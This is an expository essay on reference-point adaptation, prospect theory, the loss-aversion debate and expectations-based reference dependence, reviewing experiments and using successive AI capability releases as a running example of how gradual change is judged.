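# Reference-point adaptation and status quo bias in judging incremental change

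## What a reference point is and why it matters for small changes

People usually judge a state of affairs by comparing it with another, which psychologists and economists call the reference point. Anything above the reference point counts as a gain, and anything below it counts as a loss. Reference points can shift, a process called adaptation. For example, an employee who gets a raise may come to treat the new salary as normal and judge the next raise against it. Adaptation can distort judgment when change comes in many small steps, because people judge each step separately and don't compare the end of the series with its beginning. Status quo bias, the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current or previously chosen one, may add to the distortion. Both bear on the claim that each new AI system looks like a minor advance because people compare it with the last one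 and forget where the series started.

Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a capability test. A researcher who remembers when systems scored 0 sees a gain of 60. A customer who has been using the previous system, which scored 55, sees a gain of 5. An investor who expected 70 sees a shortfall of 10. These three people could agree on every score the system gets and still disagree about whether it is a triumph, a modest upgrade or a letdown.

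### Prospect theory

The standard account of such judgements is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. They proposed that people value each outcome as a change from a reference point, whereas economists had usually assumed that people cared about final wealth. They also proposed that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. For example, raising a gain from $10 to $20 feels like more than raising it from $1,010 to $1,020.

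Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, turned these claims into a formula. If x is the distance from the reference point, its value v is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent below 1 produces the diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ (lambda). If λ were 1, gains and losses would weigh the same. A gain of 10 has a value of 10^0.88, or about 7.6. A loss of 10 has a value of −2.25 × 7.6, or about −17.1. Doubling the gain to 20 raises its value only to about 14.0. The formula gives the following results for the three observers of the AI system.

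| Reference point | Judged change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, the start | +60 | 36.7 |
| Level 55, the predecessor | +5 | 4.1 |
| Level 70, the expected level | −10 | −17.1 |

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from 25 graduate students choosing among bets in dollars, and the published values are medians. The values don't measure how impressed a customer is, and their signs are safer to carry over to other subjects than their sizes.

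The same experiment shows what a reference point does. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to name the prize that would make two coin-flip bets equally attractive. One bet was to lose $20 or win $50, and the other was to lose $50 or win an amount the participant filled in. The median answer was $112, so participants wanted $62 more in possible winnings to offset $30 more in possible losses. The researchers then raised the three fixed amounts by $70, so that one bet was to win $50 or $120 and the other was to win $20 or an amount the participant filled in. The median answer was now $149, so participants wanted only $29 more in the larger prize to offset $30 less in the smaller one. The gaps between the fixed amounts were unchanged, but participants asked for less than half as much compensation when no outcome was a loss.

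Diminishing sensitivity has held up well since. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers and found average patterns in line with it.

The formula does not specify the point from which to measure x. The 1979 paper usually took this to be the status quo, though it allowed that people might measure from an expectation or an aspiration instead. It also allowed that the reference point might lag behind a change in wealth. A bettor at the racetrack who is down $100 and has not adjusted to the loss may keep measuring from the money he arrived with, and take risks he would otherwise refuse. But the paper gave no rule for when his reference point moves or how far. Thirteen years later, Tversky and Kahneman still wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", where framing is the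 stage at which a person settles what the outcomes are and what to measure them from.

Theorists have since proposed different rules for setting the reference point. Some derive it from what a person expects to happen, while Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, derives both it and the degree of loss aversion from a maximisation problem. Without an agreed rule, the theory is also harder to test, because a researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the data can explain almost any result. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, calls such after-the-fact stories one of the theory's least satisfactory elements.

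### The dispute over loss aversion

Loss aversion is the most famous part of prospect theory and now the most contested. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Gal was blunter in a Scientific American essay, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*.

Gal and Rucker's main complaint is that the classic experiments on loss aversion confuse losing something with doing something. In the best known of these, recounted in Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, researchers gave coffee mugs to half of a class at Cornell University. The owners wanted more than $5 on average to part with a mug, and the other students would pay only about half that. Loss aversion explains the gap, but so does inertia, since an owner who does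 nothing keeps the mug. So Gal and Rucker told mug owners they would lose their mugs and asked how much they would pay to keep them. That amount was close to what other people would pay to get one.

The result counts against loss aversion, though perhaps less than it seems to. Collins points out that some of Gal and Rucker's experiments used hypothetical goods that participants never owned, and that requiring an active choice may change the reference point. For example, an owner who is told that the mug will be taken away may already think of it as lost.

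Bets give a cleaner test of loss aversion. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reports data from 17,720 people in five samples. In four large surveys of American households, the median loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 2.0. Only about 4% of those asked would take a coin flip to win or lose $100, and only a quarter would take one to win $100 or lose $50. The surveys included more than 3,000 millionaires, whose median λ was also 2, which counts against critics' suggestion that such refusals reflect ordinary caution among people with little money. The evidence was weaker in the fifth sample, 360 European car buyers who considered coin flips with a €6 prize and had a mean λ of only 1.12.

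Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, then challenged how these studies asked the question. A typical list pairs a $100 prize with losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, in rising order. Nearly all the losses are smaller than the prize, so mistakes push the estimated λ upwards. They calculated that answering at random would give an average λ of about 3.5. When they reran the small-stakes task with its original items, they got the original result, and only 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When they used losses from $4 to $8, centred on the $6 prize, and shuffled the order, 51% accepted that bet, and the mean λ was 0.92.

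The size of the bet mattered a great deal. In one of their studies, 64% of participants accepted an even bet of $10, 50% accepted one of $20 and 34.5% accepted one of $40. At stakes of around $100, loss aversion returned, with a mean λ of 1.54 across their studies. They also ran the $6 version with real money, and 68.5% took the bet. That last figure is somewhat suspect because the experimenters had just given each participant $8 to play with. A participant who still measured from before the deposit would be $2 up even after losing the flip.

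Meta-analyses disagree about the size of λ. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. An earlier meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, with stricter inclusion criteria, got 1.31. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, reports that Yechiam and Zeif got 1.07 when they reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data using only bets with equal gains and losses in no particular order. Largely the same data can therefore put λ near 2 or near 1, depending on which bets researchers consider a fair test. People also vary. In paid surveys of about 3,000 Americans, Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) found that around half would accept bets that lose money on average.

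The defenders have made some concessions. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) thought Gal and Rucker's conclusion was overstated but their overall message was worthwhile. Kahneman told Undark that people need not show loss aversion in every context, and that the idea is useful whether or not it is true. Johnson, a co-author of the reply with the five samples, was less conciliatory, saying that without loss aversion one is left with a "zoo of partial explanations".

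The most defensible reading is that loss aversion is real for stakes that matter to the person choosing, and weak or absent for trivial ones. The figure of 2.25 is not universal. For anyone interested in gradual change, this dependence on size may be the most important finding in the dispute. If it also holds for harms other than lost money, people might never give a large loss that arrives in small pieces the extra weight they would give it if it came all at once. However, that would be a large extrapolation from experiments with coin flips.

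### Reference dependence without loss aversion

All of this is consistent with the idea that people judge outcomes from a reference point. Setting λ to 1 in the 1992 formula removes loss aversion, but the system at level 60 is still worth +4.1 to the customer and −7.6 to the investor. The investor is still disappointed, though less than before.

Mellers et al. (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, tested this by asking people to imagine a commute and rate their feelings about it from −5 to +5. Participants who started with a 20-minute commute rated it 1.46. Adding 20 minutes lowered the rating by 4.24 points, while removing 20 minutes raised it by only 2.22, as loss aversion predicts. Participants who started with a 40-minute commute rated it −1.43 and showed the opposite pattern. The longer commute lowered their rating by 2.02 points, while the shorter one raised it by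 3.74. The same reversal appeared for salaries, winter temperatures and city safety, with losses weighing more when the starting point was pleasant and gains weighing more when it was unpleasant.

People who already had a 20-minute commute rated it 1.46, while people who had come down from 40 minutes rated it 2.31. A 40-minute commute scored −1.43 as the normal state and −2.78 as a change for the worse. These are imagined feelings, and the answers depend on the question. When asked whether the gain or the loss would stir the stronger emotion, participants mostly picked the loss, whatever their starting point. The starting point still shifted the rating of the same commute in both directions, which is what matters for judging gradual change.

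Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also titled *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that people may use several reference points at once and that even the status quo need not feel neutral. The customer who compares the new AI system with its predecessor may also compare it with level 0 if reminded of it.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The reference point for judging a series of changes can be a fixed or a moving baseline. A fixed baseline is the state at a particular earlier date, and it remains the standard of comparison however much changes later. A moving baseline resets to the new state after each step. Suppose AI systems climb from level 0 to level 60 in twelve releases of 5 points each. The successive releases register as 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 against a fixed baseline at 0, but each registers as 5 against a moving baseline.

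A moving baseline can be appropriate. A company deciding whether to replace its current system needs to know what the replacement would add, and the distance from level 0 doesn't help it decide. A moving baseline also preserves the total change, since anyone who records the twelve differences can add them up to get 60.

Under prospect theory's formula, small changes valued separately add up to more than a single change of the same total size. A gain of 5 has a value of about 4.1, so twelve of them come to about 49, compared with 36.7 for a single gain of 60. Twelve losses of 5 likewise come to about −111, compared with −83 for a single loss of 60. Someone who felt every step and added them up would therefore react more strongly to gradual change than to sudden change.

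A moving baseline hides a large change only if each step is no longer counted once the reference point has moved past it, or if the decision depends on one step at a time. Suppose a safety office orders a full review whenever capability rises by 10 points. With the same data and threshold, it would let twelve releases pass without a review if it measured from the last release, but would order one at the second release if it measured from level 0.

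Whether a moving baseline hides a large total change depends on how quickly people's reference points move and which past states they still remember. It also depends on the rules institutions write for themselves and on whether the effects of the steps accumulate. The investor in the opening example complicates this, because that investor measures from a level no system has ever reached.

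## Expectations as reference points

The investor's disappointment is hard to explain if people measure outcomes from the present or the past. The system at level 60 is better than everything before it, yet the investor still counts a loss of 10. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed a theory for cases like this, in which people measure outcomes from what they recently expected to happen. The theory includes a rule for working out those expectations. Charles-Cadogan, who has a competing theory, calls it the most prominent framework that derives the reference point within the model.

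Kőszegi and Rabin rely largely on everyday examples to argue that people judge outcomes against their expectations rather than the status quo. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 is richer than before, but she will see the lower salary as a loss. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go. A merchant doesn't feel a loss when he sells his stock, because he always meant to sell it. Kőszegi and Rabin also argued that most older experiments couldn't separate expectations from the status quo. A student who receives a mug in a laboratory usually expects to keep it, so the two are the same.

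A worker who counts on a raise every year may treat a year without one as a loss, even though her pay hasn't fallen. Similarly, an AI company whose releases gain 5 points each, after years of gaining 10, could disappoint its customers even though its systems are still improving.

### How the model scores an outcome

For an outcome c and a reference point r, the model gives a person's utility as

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

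The first term, m(c), is consumption utility, the value of having c regardless of what anyone expected. The second term is gain-loss utility, which depends on how much better or worse c is than r. The function μ (mu) has the same general shape as prospect theory's value function, but researchers often simplify it to two straight lines, with a slope of η (eta) for gains and a steeper slope of ηλ for losses. The first term is the important departure from prospect theory, because it means a person cares about the outcome itself as well as how it compares with r.

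Suppose the slope is 1 for gains and 2.25 for losses, and each unit of improvement has a consumption utility of 1. Someone who expected an improvement of 10 but got 6 gains 6 from the improvement and loses 4 × 2.25 = 9 from the shortfall of 4, for a total of −3. Someone who expected no change gains 6 from the same improvement and another 6 because it exceeded their expectation by 6, for a total of 12.

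| Expected improvement | Actual improvement | Consumption utility | Gain-loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | −9 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −22.5 | −22.5 |

In the last row nothing has changed, but the total is −22.5 because an expected improvement that doesn't happen counts as a loss. An unexpected improvement of 6 scores higher than a fully expected improvement of 10.

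The −3 means that the disappointed person is worse off than if she had expected no improvement and got none. Refusing the improvement would still leave her worse off, because having expected 10, she would score −22.5 with nothing. With these slopes, someone who expects 10 needs to get about 6.9 to score above zero.

People rarely expect one outcome with certainty, so the reference point in the model can be a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The person compares what she gets with each possible outcome and weights each comparison by how likely she thought that outcome was. If she had thought improvements of 0 and 10 equally likely, an actual improvement of 6 would count as half a gain of 6 and half a loss of 4. The total would be 6 + 3 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is higher than if she had been certain of an improvement of 10.

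The model is vaguer about timing. The beliefs that count are those a person held between first focusing on the matter and shortly before the outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who learns, five minutes beforehand, that she won't receive $100 she had long expected. She believes the news at once, but five minutes later she still feels the loss. They don't say how long the old expectation would last, and they leave researchers to judge which expectations count as recent. That judgment matters. *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) reports an experiment in which a simple change in the framing of a decision changed when people first focused on it, and their reference points with it.

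### Plans that people would carry out

If any expectation could serve as a reference point, the theory could explain almost any choice. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore assume that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own behaviour. This means a person can expect to follow a plan only if she would want to carry it out given that expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium.

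Their example is a shopper looking at shoes. Say the shoes are worth $100 to her and cost $120, and her slopes are again 1 for gains and 2.25 for losses. If she arrives expecting to buy, buying scores 100 − 120 = −20, with no added gain or loss because she expected it. Leaving without the shoes saves her $120 she expected to spend, but she also loses shoes she already thought of as hers, so leaving scores 120 − 225 = −105, and she buys. If she arrives expecting not to buy, leaving scores 0 and buying scores −190, so she leaves.

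Both plans are personal equilibria, and with these slopes the same is true at any price between about $62 and $162. In the theory, a person who can choose among such plans picks the one with the highest score, called the preferred personal equilibrium. The shopper then buys only if the price is below $100.

*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) applies the model to insurance. Suppose a person faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, the premium feels like a loss, and she declines because, with diminishing sensitivity, a sure loss of $55 feels worse than an even chance of losing $100. If she had planned to pay $55, the premium no longer feels like a loss. Going uninsured now gives her even odds of ending up $55 ahead or $45 behind, so if she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she buys the insurance.

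The 2007 paper also covers commitments that people make long before the outcome. They then have time to adjust their expectations to their choice, and they take this into account when choosing. The predictions in several of the experiments below come from this version of the model, called choice-acclimating personal equilibrium.

### Why foreseen steps are not misjudged

Kőszegi and Rabin proved a result that limits what their theory can explain about gradual change. They set diminishing sensitivity aside and showed that a person who faces no uncertainty and follows her preferred plan chooses whatever has the highest consumption utility. Every outcome matches what she expected, so the gain-loss term is zero and loss aversion does not affect her choices or her welfare.

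A customer who foresees all twelve AI releases of 5 points each feels no gain at any of them, because each one arrives as expected. She may well sound unimpressed, and her lack of excitement is not an error. But m(c) still reflects the level, and if she has to choose between the system at level 60 and the one at level 0, she weighs a difference of 60. The same would hold for a series of foreseen harms.

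So a moving reference point is not enough to produce bad decisions in this model. They must have another cause, such as a wrong forecast or a decision that leaves out part of the series. A person can also get stuck in a plan other than her preferred one, like the shopper who pays $120 for $100 shoes because she expected to.

Uncertainty also brings back loss aversion. Suppose the shopper thinks the shoes may be free today and otherwise far too expensive, and then finds them at a price in between. With the slopes above, she would pay up to about $65 if she had given free shoes a 10% chance, and up to about $96 if she had given them a 90% chance. She would pay more in the second case because going without the shoes hurts more when she had a stronger expectation of having them, which is called the attachment effect.

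### Experiments on effort

To test the model, researchers have to change what people expect and nothing else. *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) did this with a deliberately pointless job. Students counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones for 20 cents a table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One paid whatever the student had earned, and the other paid a fixed sum, which was €3 for one group and €7 for another.

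In standard economics, the fixed sum shouldn't affect effort, because working harder doesn't change it. In the expectations model, it is part of what the student expects. If she has earned less than the fixed sum, she will be disappointed if the envelope pays only her earnings, so she has an extra reason to continue. Once she has earned more, she would instead be disappointed to get the fixed sum, and further work would increase that disappointment. With slopes of 1 and 2.25, one more table is worth about 16 cents to her below the fixed sum and about 4 cents above it. Many students should therefore stop when their earnings equal the fixed sum.

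The 60 students with the €3 envelope stopped at €7.37 on average, and the 60 with the €7 envelope stopped at €9.22. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3% of the €3 group. Another 60 students saw "3 euros" just as often, but as a possible bonus on top of guaranteed earnings, and only 3.3% of them stopped at €3. This makes it unlikely that students in the €3 group stopped at €3 merely because they saw the number.

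Later work has cast some doubt on the result. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, notes that the students didn't know about the other group. Some may have taken €7 as a hint about how much work the experimenters wanted. A 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues with 318 people found an effect about a third as large, which was not statistically significant.

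Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, changed the design so that in three groups the alternative to earned pay was a lottery between $0 and $14. Everyone saw the same two amounts, and only the probabilities differed. The overall chance of getting the $14 was one in eight, two in eight or three in eight. If people follow their preferred plans, effort should rise with that chance. Average earnings were $7.35, $4.86 and $8.34, respectively. Heffetz knows of no model that explains the dip in the middle. Some of it may be chance, since each group had only about 30 people, but earnings did not rise steadily as the theory predicts.

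### Experiments on ownership

Other tests use the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more after receiving it. If expectations cause the effect, people should grow most attached to things they are confident of keeping. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people a mug and either a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to swap it for a pen. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance.

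That experiment had just 45 participants, and an earlier version with 63 found the opposite: 38% of people with a low chance of being able to swap their mug kept it, compared with 71% of those with a high chance. People in the earlier version didn't know that their odds had been set at random, so they may have reasoned that a mug they could hardly ever swap was probably the worse item. In a separate experiment in *Expectations as Endowments*, people valued an item 20–30% more when they had a high chance of getting it. The 2016 replication team repeated this second experiment with a larger sample and found an effect about two thirds as large, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

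Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, ran a very similar exchange experiment and follow-up experiments, with 560 participants in total. A coin toss gave each person a mug or a pen, and the chance of being allowed to swap was again low or high. Heffetz and List found no evidence that expectations alone could produce the endowment effect. In one of the experiments, people who would probably be free to swap were 31 percentage points more likely to choose the mug if the coin toss had given them one. Among people who would almost certainly keep what they had, the gap was only 11 points, though under the theory it should be at least as large. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but the data rule out an effect as large as Ericson and Fuster's.

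Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, tested directly for the attachment effect. He had 65 students each draw one of ten marbles at random and gave a water bottle to anyone who drew blue. Some students had one blue marble among their ten, and others had seven. He then asked the losers what they would pay for a bottle. Those who had had a 70% chance of winning offered $4.22 on average, and those who had had a 10% chance offered $4.12. Under common assumptions about loss aversion, the model predicts a difference of about 55%. Owning the bottle had a far larger effect, since winners wanted about $3 more to sell one than losers would pay to buy one.

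With only 29 losers, the experiment can't exclude a modest effect. The result also fits two opposite explanations. The students may have dropped their expectations as soon as they saw the marble, or they may never have had time to form any that mattered.

### Knowing the odds and getting used to them

Heffetz suspected that people can understand a probability before it has sunk in, and that only expectations that have sunk in work as reference points. So he repeated the exchange experiment with a bottle and a chocolate bar, and this time a die would decide whether people's choices counted. Beforehand, they rolled the die 18 times and coloured in a square for each result. Some recorded whether they had rolled a four, which would later determine whether their choice counted. Others recorded whether the number was odd or even, which would have no effect on whether it counted.

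Heffetz then pooled his results with comparable ones from Heffetz and List, for 822 people in all. Without a relevant demonstration, the item the coin assigned shifted people's choices by 21 points when a swap was likely and by 7 points when it was unlikely. With one, the shifts were 2 and 20 points respectively, much closer to what the theory predicts. The contrast had a p-value of 0.02, which he calls only suggestive. He also tried similar demonstrations in the table-counting task, with 127 and then 120 people, and found no clear effect.

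Success in one of two settings is weak evidence for the idea. If it does hold more widely, someone who has only read a forecast of rapid AI progress may not judge the next system by that forecast, while someone who is used to large improvements may judge it by the improvements they have come to expect.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, offer a different explanation for the mixed results. Earlier tests relied on the assumption that everyone is loss-averse. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning they give a gain more weight than a loss of the same size, so their λ is below 1. In the model, higher expectations should push these people in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. An experiment could therefore show no average effect even if expectations affect almost everybody.

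Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite estimates that gain-seeking people make up an average of 22% of participants across laboratory studies and up to 59% of the general population. The trait is fairly stable over time and correlates with gambling and investing in the stock market.

They therefore ran two experiments that measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing expectations. In the first, 500 students said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 rates of pay. Ten were certain, such as 20 cents a line. The others were coin flips with the same averages, such as 10 or 30 cents. A loss-averse person offers less work when the pay is uncertain, and a gain-seeking person offers more. Of the 453 people with usable answers, 71% were classified as loss-averse and 29% as gain-seeking, with an average λ of 1.65. These labels are rough, since for half the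 people the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether λ was above or below 1.

The students then made two more decisions. In both, there was a 50% chance that they would get 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The chance of getting the $20 was 45% in one decision and 5% in the other. Students offered about 26% more work when the $20 was more likely, and the increase tended to be larger for people with a higher λ, though the correlation was a modest 0.18.

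The second experiment had 1,024 participants in Bonn. Each received one of two items, such as a picnic mat or a thermos, and said which they preferred. The researchers took an unusually strong preference for the item in hand as a sign of loss aversion, and classed 76% of people as loss-averse and 24% as gain-seeking. Everyone then received an item from a different pair and could keep it or swap it. In some sessions, they had a 50% chance of being forced to swap. Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019), in *Randomizing Endowments*, had already used forced swaps with 930 people and found what they called tentative support for the theory.

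The threat of a forced swap means that a person who tries to keep her item no longer knows which one she will take home. A loss-averse person can avoid that uncertainty by agreeing to swap, while a gain-seeking person likes the gamble and so has more reason to try to keep her item. On average the threat made no difference, and 38% of people chose to swap either way. But its effect varied with λ. According to the fitted line, the threat made a person with a λ of 2.5 about 21 percentage points more likely to swap, and a person with a λ of 0.5 about 23 points less likely.

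Campos-Mercade and colleagues concede that several results don't fit the model. In the effort experiment, gain-seeking people should have worked less when the $20 was likely, but on average they worked slightly more. Loss-averse people responded less than their λ implied. In the exchange experiment, the effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5 rather than the predicted 1. People who were more loss-averse were also less willing to swap when there was no threat, which the choice-acclimating version of the model doesn't predict, although ordinary personal equilibrium allows it. The researchers suggest that measurement error may explain some of this, and that the status quo, attention, anchoring or slowly adjusting reference points may also play a role.

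There are other reasons for caution. People's λ in bets was almost unrelated to their λ in the effort task (the correlation was 0.09) and didn't predict how they responded to expectations in that task. So people may be loss-averse about particular things rather than in general. In the exchange experiment, expectations and gain-loss attitudes together explained only about 2% of the variation in who swapped.

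Still, this is the best evidence so far that expectations act as reference points. The first-stage measurements predicted how people would treat a different pair of objects, which they should not have done if they were noise. This result also makes the earlier failures weaker evidence against the idea than they seemed, though nobody has shown that gain-seeking participants caused them.

### Expectations outside the laboratory

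Participants in laboratory experiments have held their expectations about mugs for only minutes. People who have held an expectation for longer may react more strongly when it is not met. Backus, Blake and Masterov (2017), in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, studied bidders in an online marketplace who were winning an auction and then suddenly lost it. Each additional day in the lead made them 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace. Time in the lead had no such effect on losers who had seen rival bids. More experienced bidders were less sensitive to disappointment. Smith lists other field studies with similar results, including one in which police performance fell after pay awards were lower than officers had expected. In studies like these, researchers have to infer people's expectations, so other explanations are harder to exclude than in an experiment.

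Even a strong expectation may not act as a reference point unless something brings it to mind. *Varying reference-point salience* (2025) reports a natural experiment on professionals with strong incentives, whose reference point was easy to see in some cases and obscured in others. Those with positive expectations outperformed those with negative ones only when the reference point was easy to see.

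## Which past state people compare with

People can use past outcomes, as well as expectations, as reference points. Someone who has lived through a series of outcomes can compare a new one with the first, the most recent, the best or an average of the earlier ones. Suppose someone bought a share for €100. Its price fell to €80, rose to €160 and then fell to €120, and a buyer now offers €130. A friend has promised to pay at least €90 for the share at any time, so the owner has a security level, an amount she is sure to get.

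| Reference point | Amount | How the €130 offer looks |
|---|---|---|
| First price | €100 | Gain of €30 |
| Latest price | €120 | Gain of €10 |
| Highest price | €160 | Loss of €30 |
| Average price | €115 | Gain of €15 |
| Security level | €90 | Gain of €40 |

The most important question about how people judge gradual change is whether they still compare with the first value after many steps, using it as something like a fixed baseline.

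### First and last prices

Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, asked people directly for their reference points. They told 55 students in Mannheim to imagine buying a share and then going on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. Each student saw 63 price histories, drawn as graphs of up to ten prices, and named the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. When the researchers asked in a pilot for a price that was neither a gain nor a loss, students thought almost exclusively of what they had paid.

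The possible reference points are usually hard to tell apart because they move together. For example, a share at a record high is also above its average. Baucells and colleagues therefore built pairs of price histories that differed in only one respect. In one pair, both shares ended at €200 and had the same high, low and average, but one had started at €250 and the other at €150. The students' neutral price averaged €235 for the first and €182 for the second. In similar comparisons, a €100 difference in the final price moved the neutral price by about €23, a €50 difference in the peak moved it by only about €4, and the lowest price had no clear effect.

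Overall, the first price received about 50% of the weight, the last price 30%, and the prices in between shared the remaining 20%. Rearranging the middle prices made no consistent difference, so the later ones among them did not count more than the earlier ones. Students differed, with 16 relying mainly on the first price, 8 on the last, and 30 on a mixture.

The journal version, published in 2011 as *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, reaches the same conclusion about first and last prices and adds that "reference prices are not recursive". This means that the new reference point cannot be worked out from just the old one and the newest price, because the first price keeps a special weight.

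This is some evidence that people remember where a series began, but the holiday experiment made remembering easy. The whole graph was on the screen, and the first price was also the price the student had supposedly paid. Someone who follows a gradual change for years may have no graph or purchase to remind them of the start. The students also received €8 whatever they answered.

### The peak

Gneezy (2005), in *Updating the Reference Level*, concluded instead that the historical peak price best described participants' reference point. Students held a hypothetical asset whose price moved at random, and they decided in each period whether to sell it. They were more willing to sell when the price was at its historical peak. Baucells and colleagues note that he didn't report statistical tests comparing the peak with the other candidate reference points.

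Real sales provide stronger evidence. Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2025), in *At the Top of the Mind*, studied British records of share trading and home sales. Investors were about 50% more likely to sell shares that had gained value since purchase but were still below an earlier peak than shares that had lost value. They were 130% more likely to sell shares that were above both the purchase price and the earlier peak than shares that had lost value. The figures for homes were 40% and 96%. Peaks from before the owner bought the asset had no effect on selling.

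Owners may regret not having sold at the peak, or they may believe the price will return to it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found signs of both. Investors bought more of a share they already owned when it was below its peak, even if the peak came before they owned it, which suggests they believed the price would return to it. But only peaks during ownership affected selling, which suggests regret. Regret may also explain why the peak mattered so little to the students in Mannheim, who were on an imaginary holiday and couldn't have sold at the top.

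If AI systems improve with every release, the latest system is always the best so far, so a customer who measures from the peak has a moving baseline. If conditions get worse at every step, the peak is the starting point, so the baseline stays fixed. People who measure from the peak should therefore lose track of a long improvement more easily than of a long decline. None of these studies tested that prediction, and it may not hold outside asset prices.

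### Choices without a history

People need a reference point even when they have no series to look back on. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) gave 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university 70 choices between two gambles. One person in three played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money, and the winnings averaged more than half a week's local salary. The researchers estimated which of six reference-point rules best explained each person's choices.

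The status quo and the security level were the most common reference points, each used by about 30% of people. In a choice between two gambles, the security level is the better of their worst outcomes. For example, if one gamble pays 100 or nothing and the other pays 75 or 25, the security level is 25, the most a person can be sure of getting. She then treats 75 and 100 as gains and 0 as a loss. About 20% of people used the gamble itself, which is a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's expectations model.

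The six rules predicted about 70% of choices, which is about as well as any rules could do, since participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when they faced the same choice twice. But Baillon and colleagues left out rules based on earlier choices, because they would have had to decide how far back people look and how people update their reference points. Their results show which reference points people use when each choice stands alone, so they are only indirect evidence about a long series of choices.

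*Reference Point Formation*, a 2015 working paper by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people also differed in their reference points. Of the three reference points compared, a status quo payoff was the most common, followed by the earnings the experimenter told participants to expect and then the average expected earnings of their peers. An average weight such as Baucells and colleagues' 50% may therefore describe few people. In a public debate about a gradual change, some people may be comparing the present with the start of the change and others with last month.

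### A simple updating rule

The simplest rule for a reference point that follows outcomes is

R(t+1) = R(t) + a × (x(t) − R(t))

Here x(t) is the outcome in period t, R(t) is the reference point, and a is the adaptation rate, the share of the gap between them that closes in one period. Suppose the reference point is 0, the outcome jumps to 10 and stays there, and a is 0.2. The reference point moves to 2, then to 3.6, and continues towards 10. The reference point is thus a weighted average of past outcomes, in which older ones count less.

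Pricing researchers often assume that customers compare current prices with past ones. For example, Chen, Hu and Hu (2015), in *Efficient Algorithms for Dynamic Pricing Problem with Reference Price Effect*, analyse how to set prices when past prices affect demand through a reference price. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, tested the idea on more than 800 vending machines. Some machines kept their original prices for three to six months, while others charged 3% or 6% more. Fewer customers came just after the increases, but the numbers recovered over the following months. Xu then used discounts to give all the machines the same prices. Customers who were used to higher prices now spent more, by 1–3% for every 10% difference in past prices. The effect faded over time, as expected if reference points gradually adjust to new prices.

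Now suppose that x rises by one unit in every period, starting from the reference point. Call the gap g(t) = x(t) − R(t). In each period, adaptation closes a share a of the gap and the next rise adds 1, so

g(t+1) = (1 − a) × g(t) + 1

The gap g stops growing when adaptation removes as much as the rise adds, which happens when a × g = 1, or g = 1/a. If a is 0.2, the gap settles at 5 units, whether x has risen by 50 units or 5,000. If each step is s units instead of one, the gap settles at s/a.

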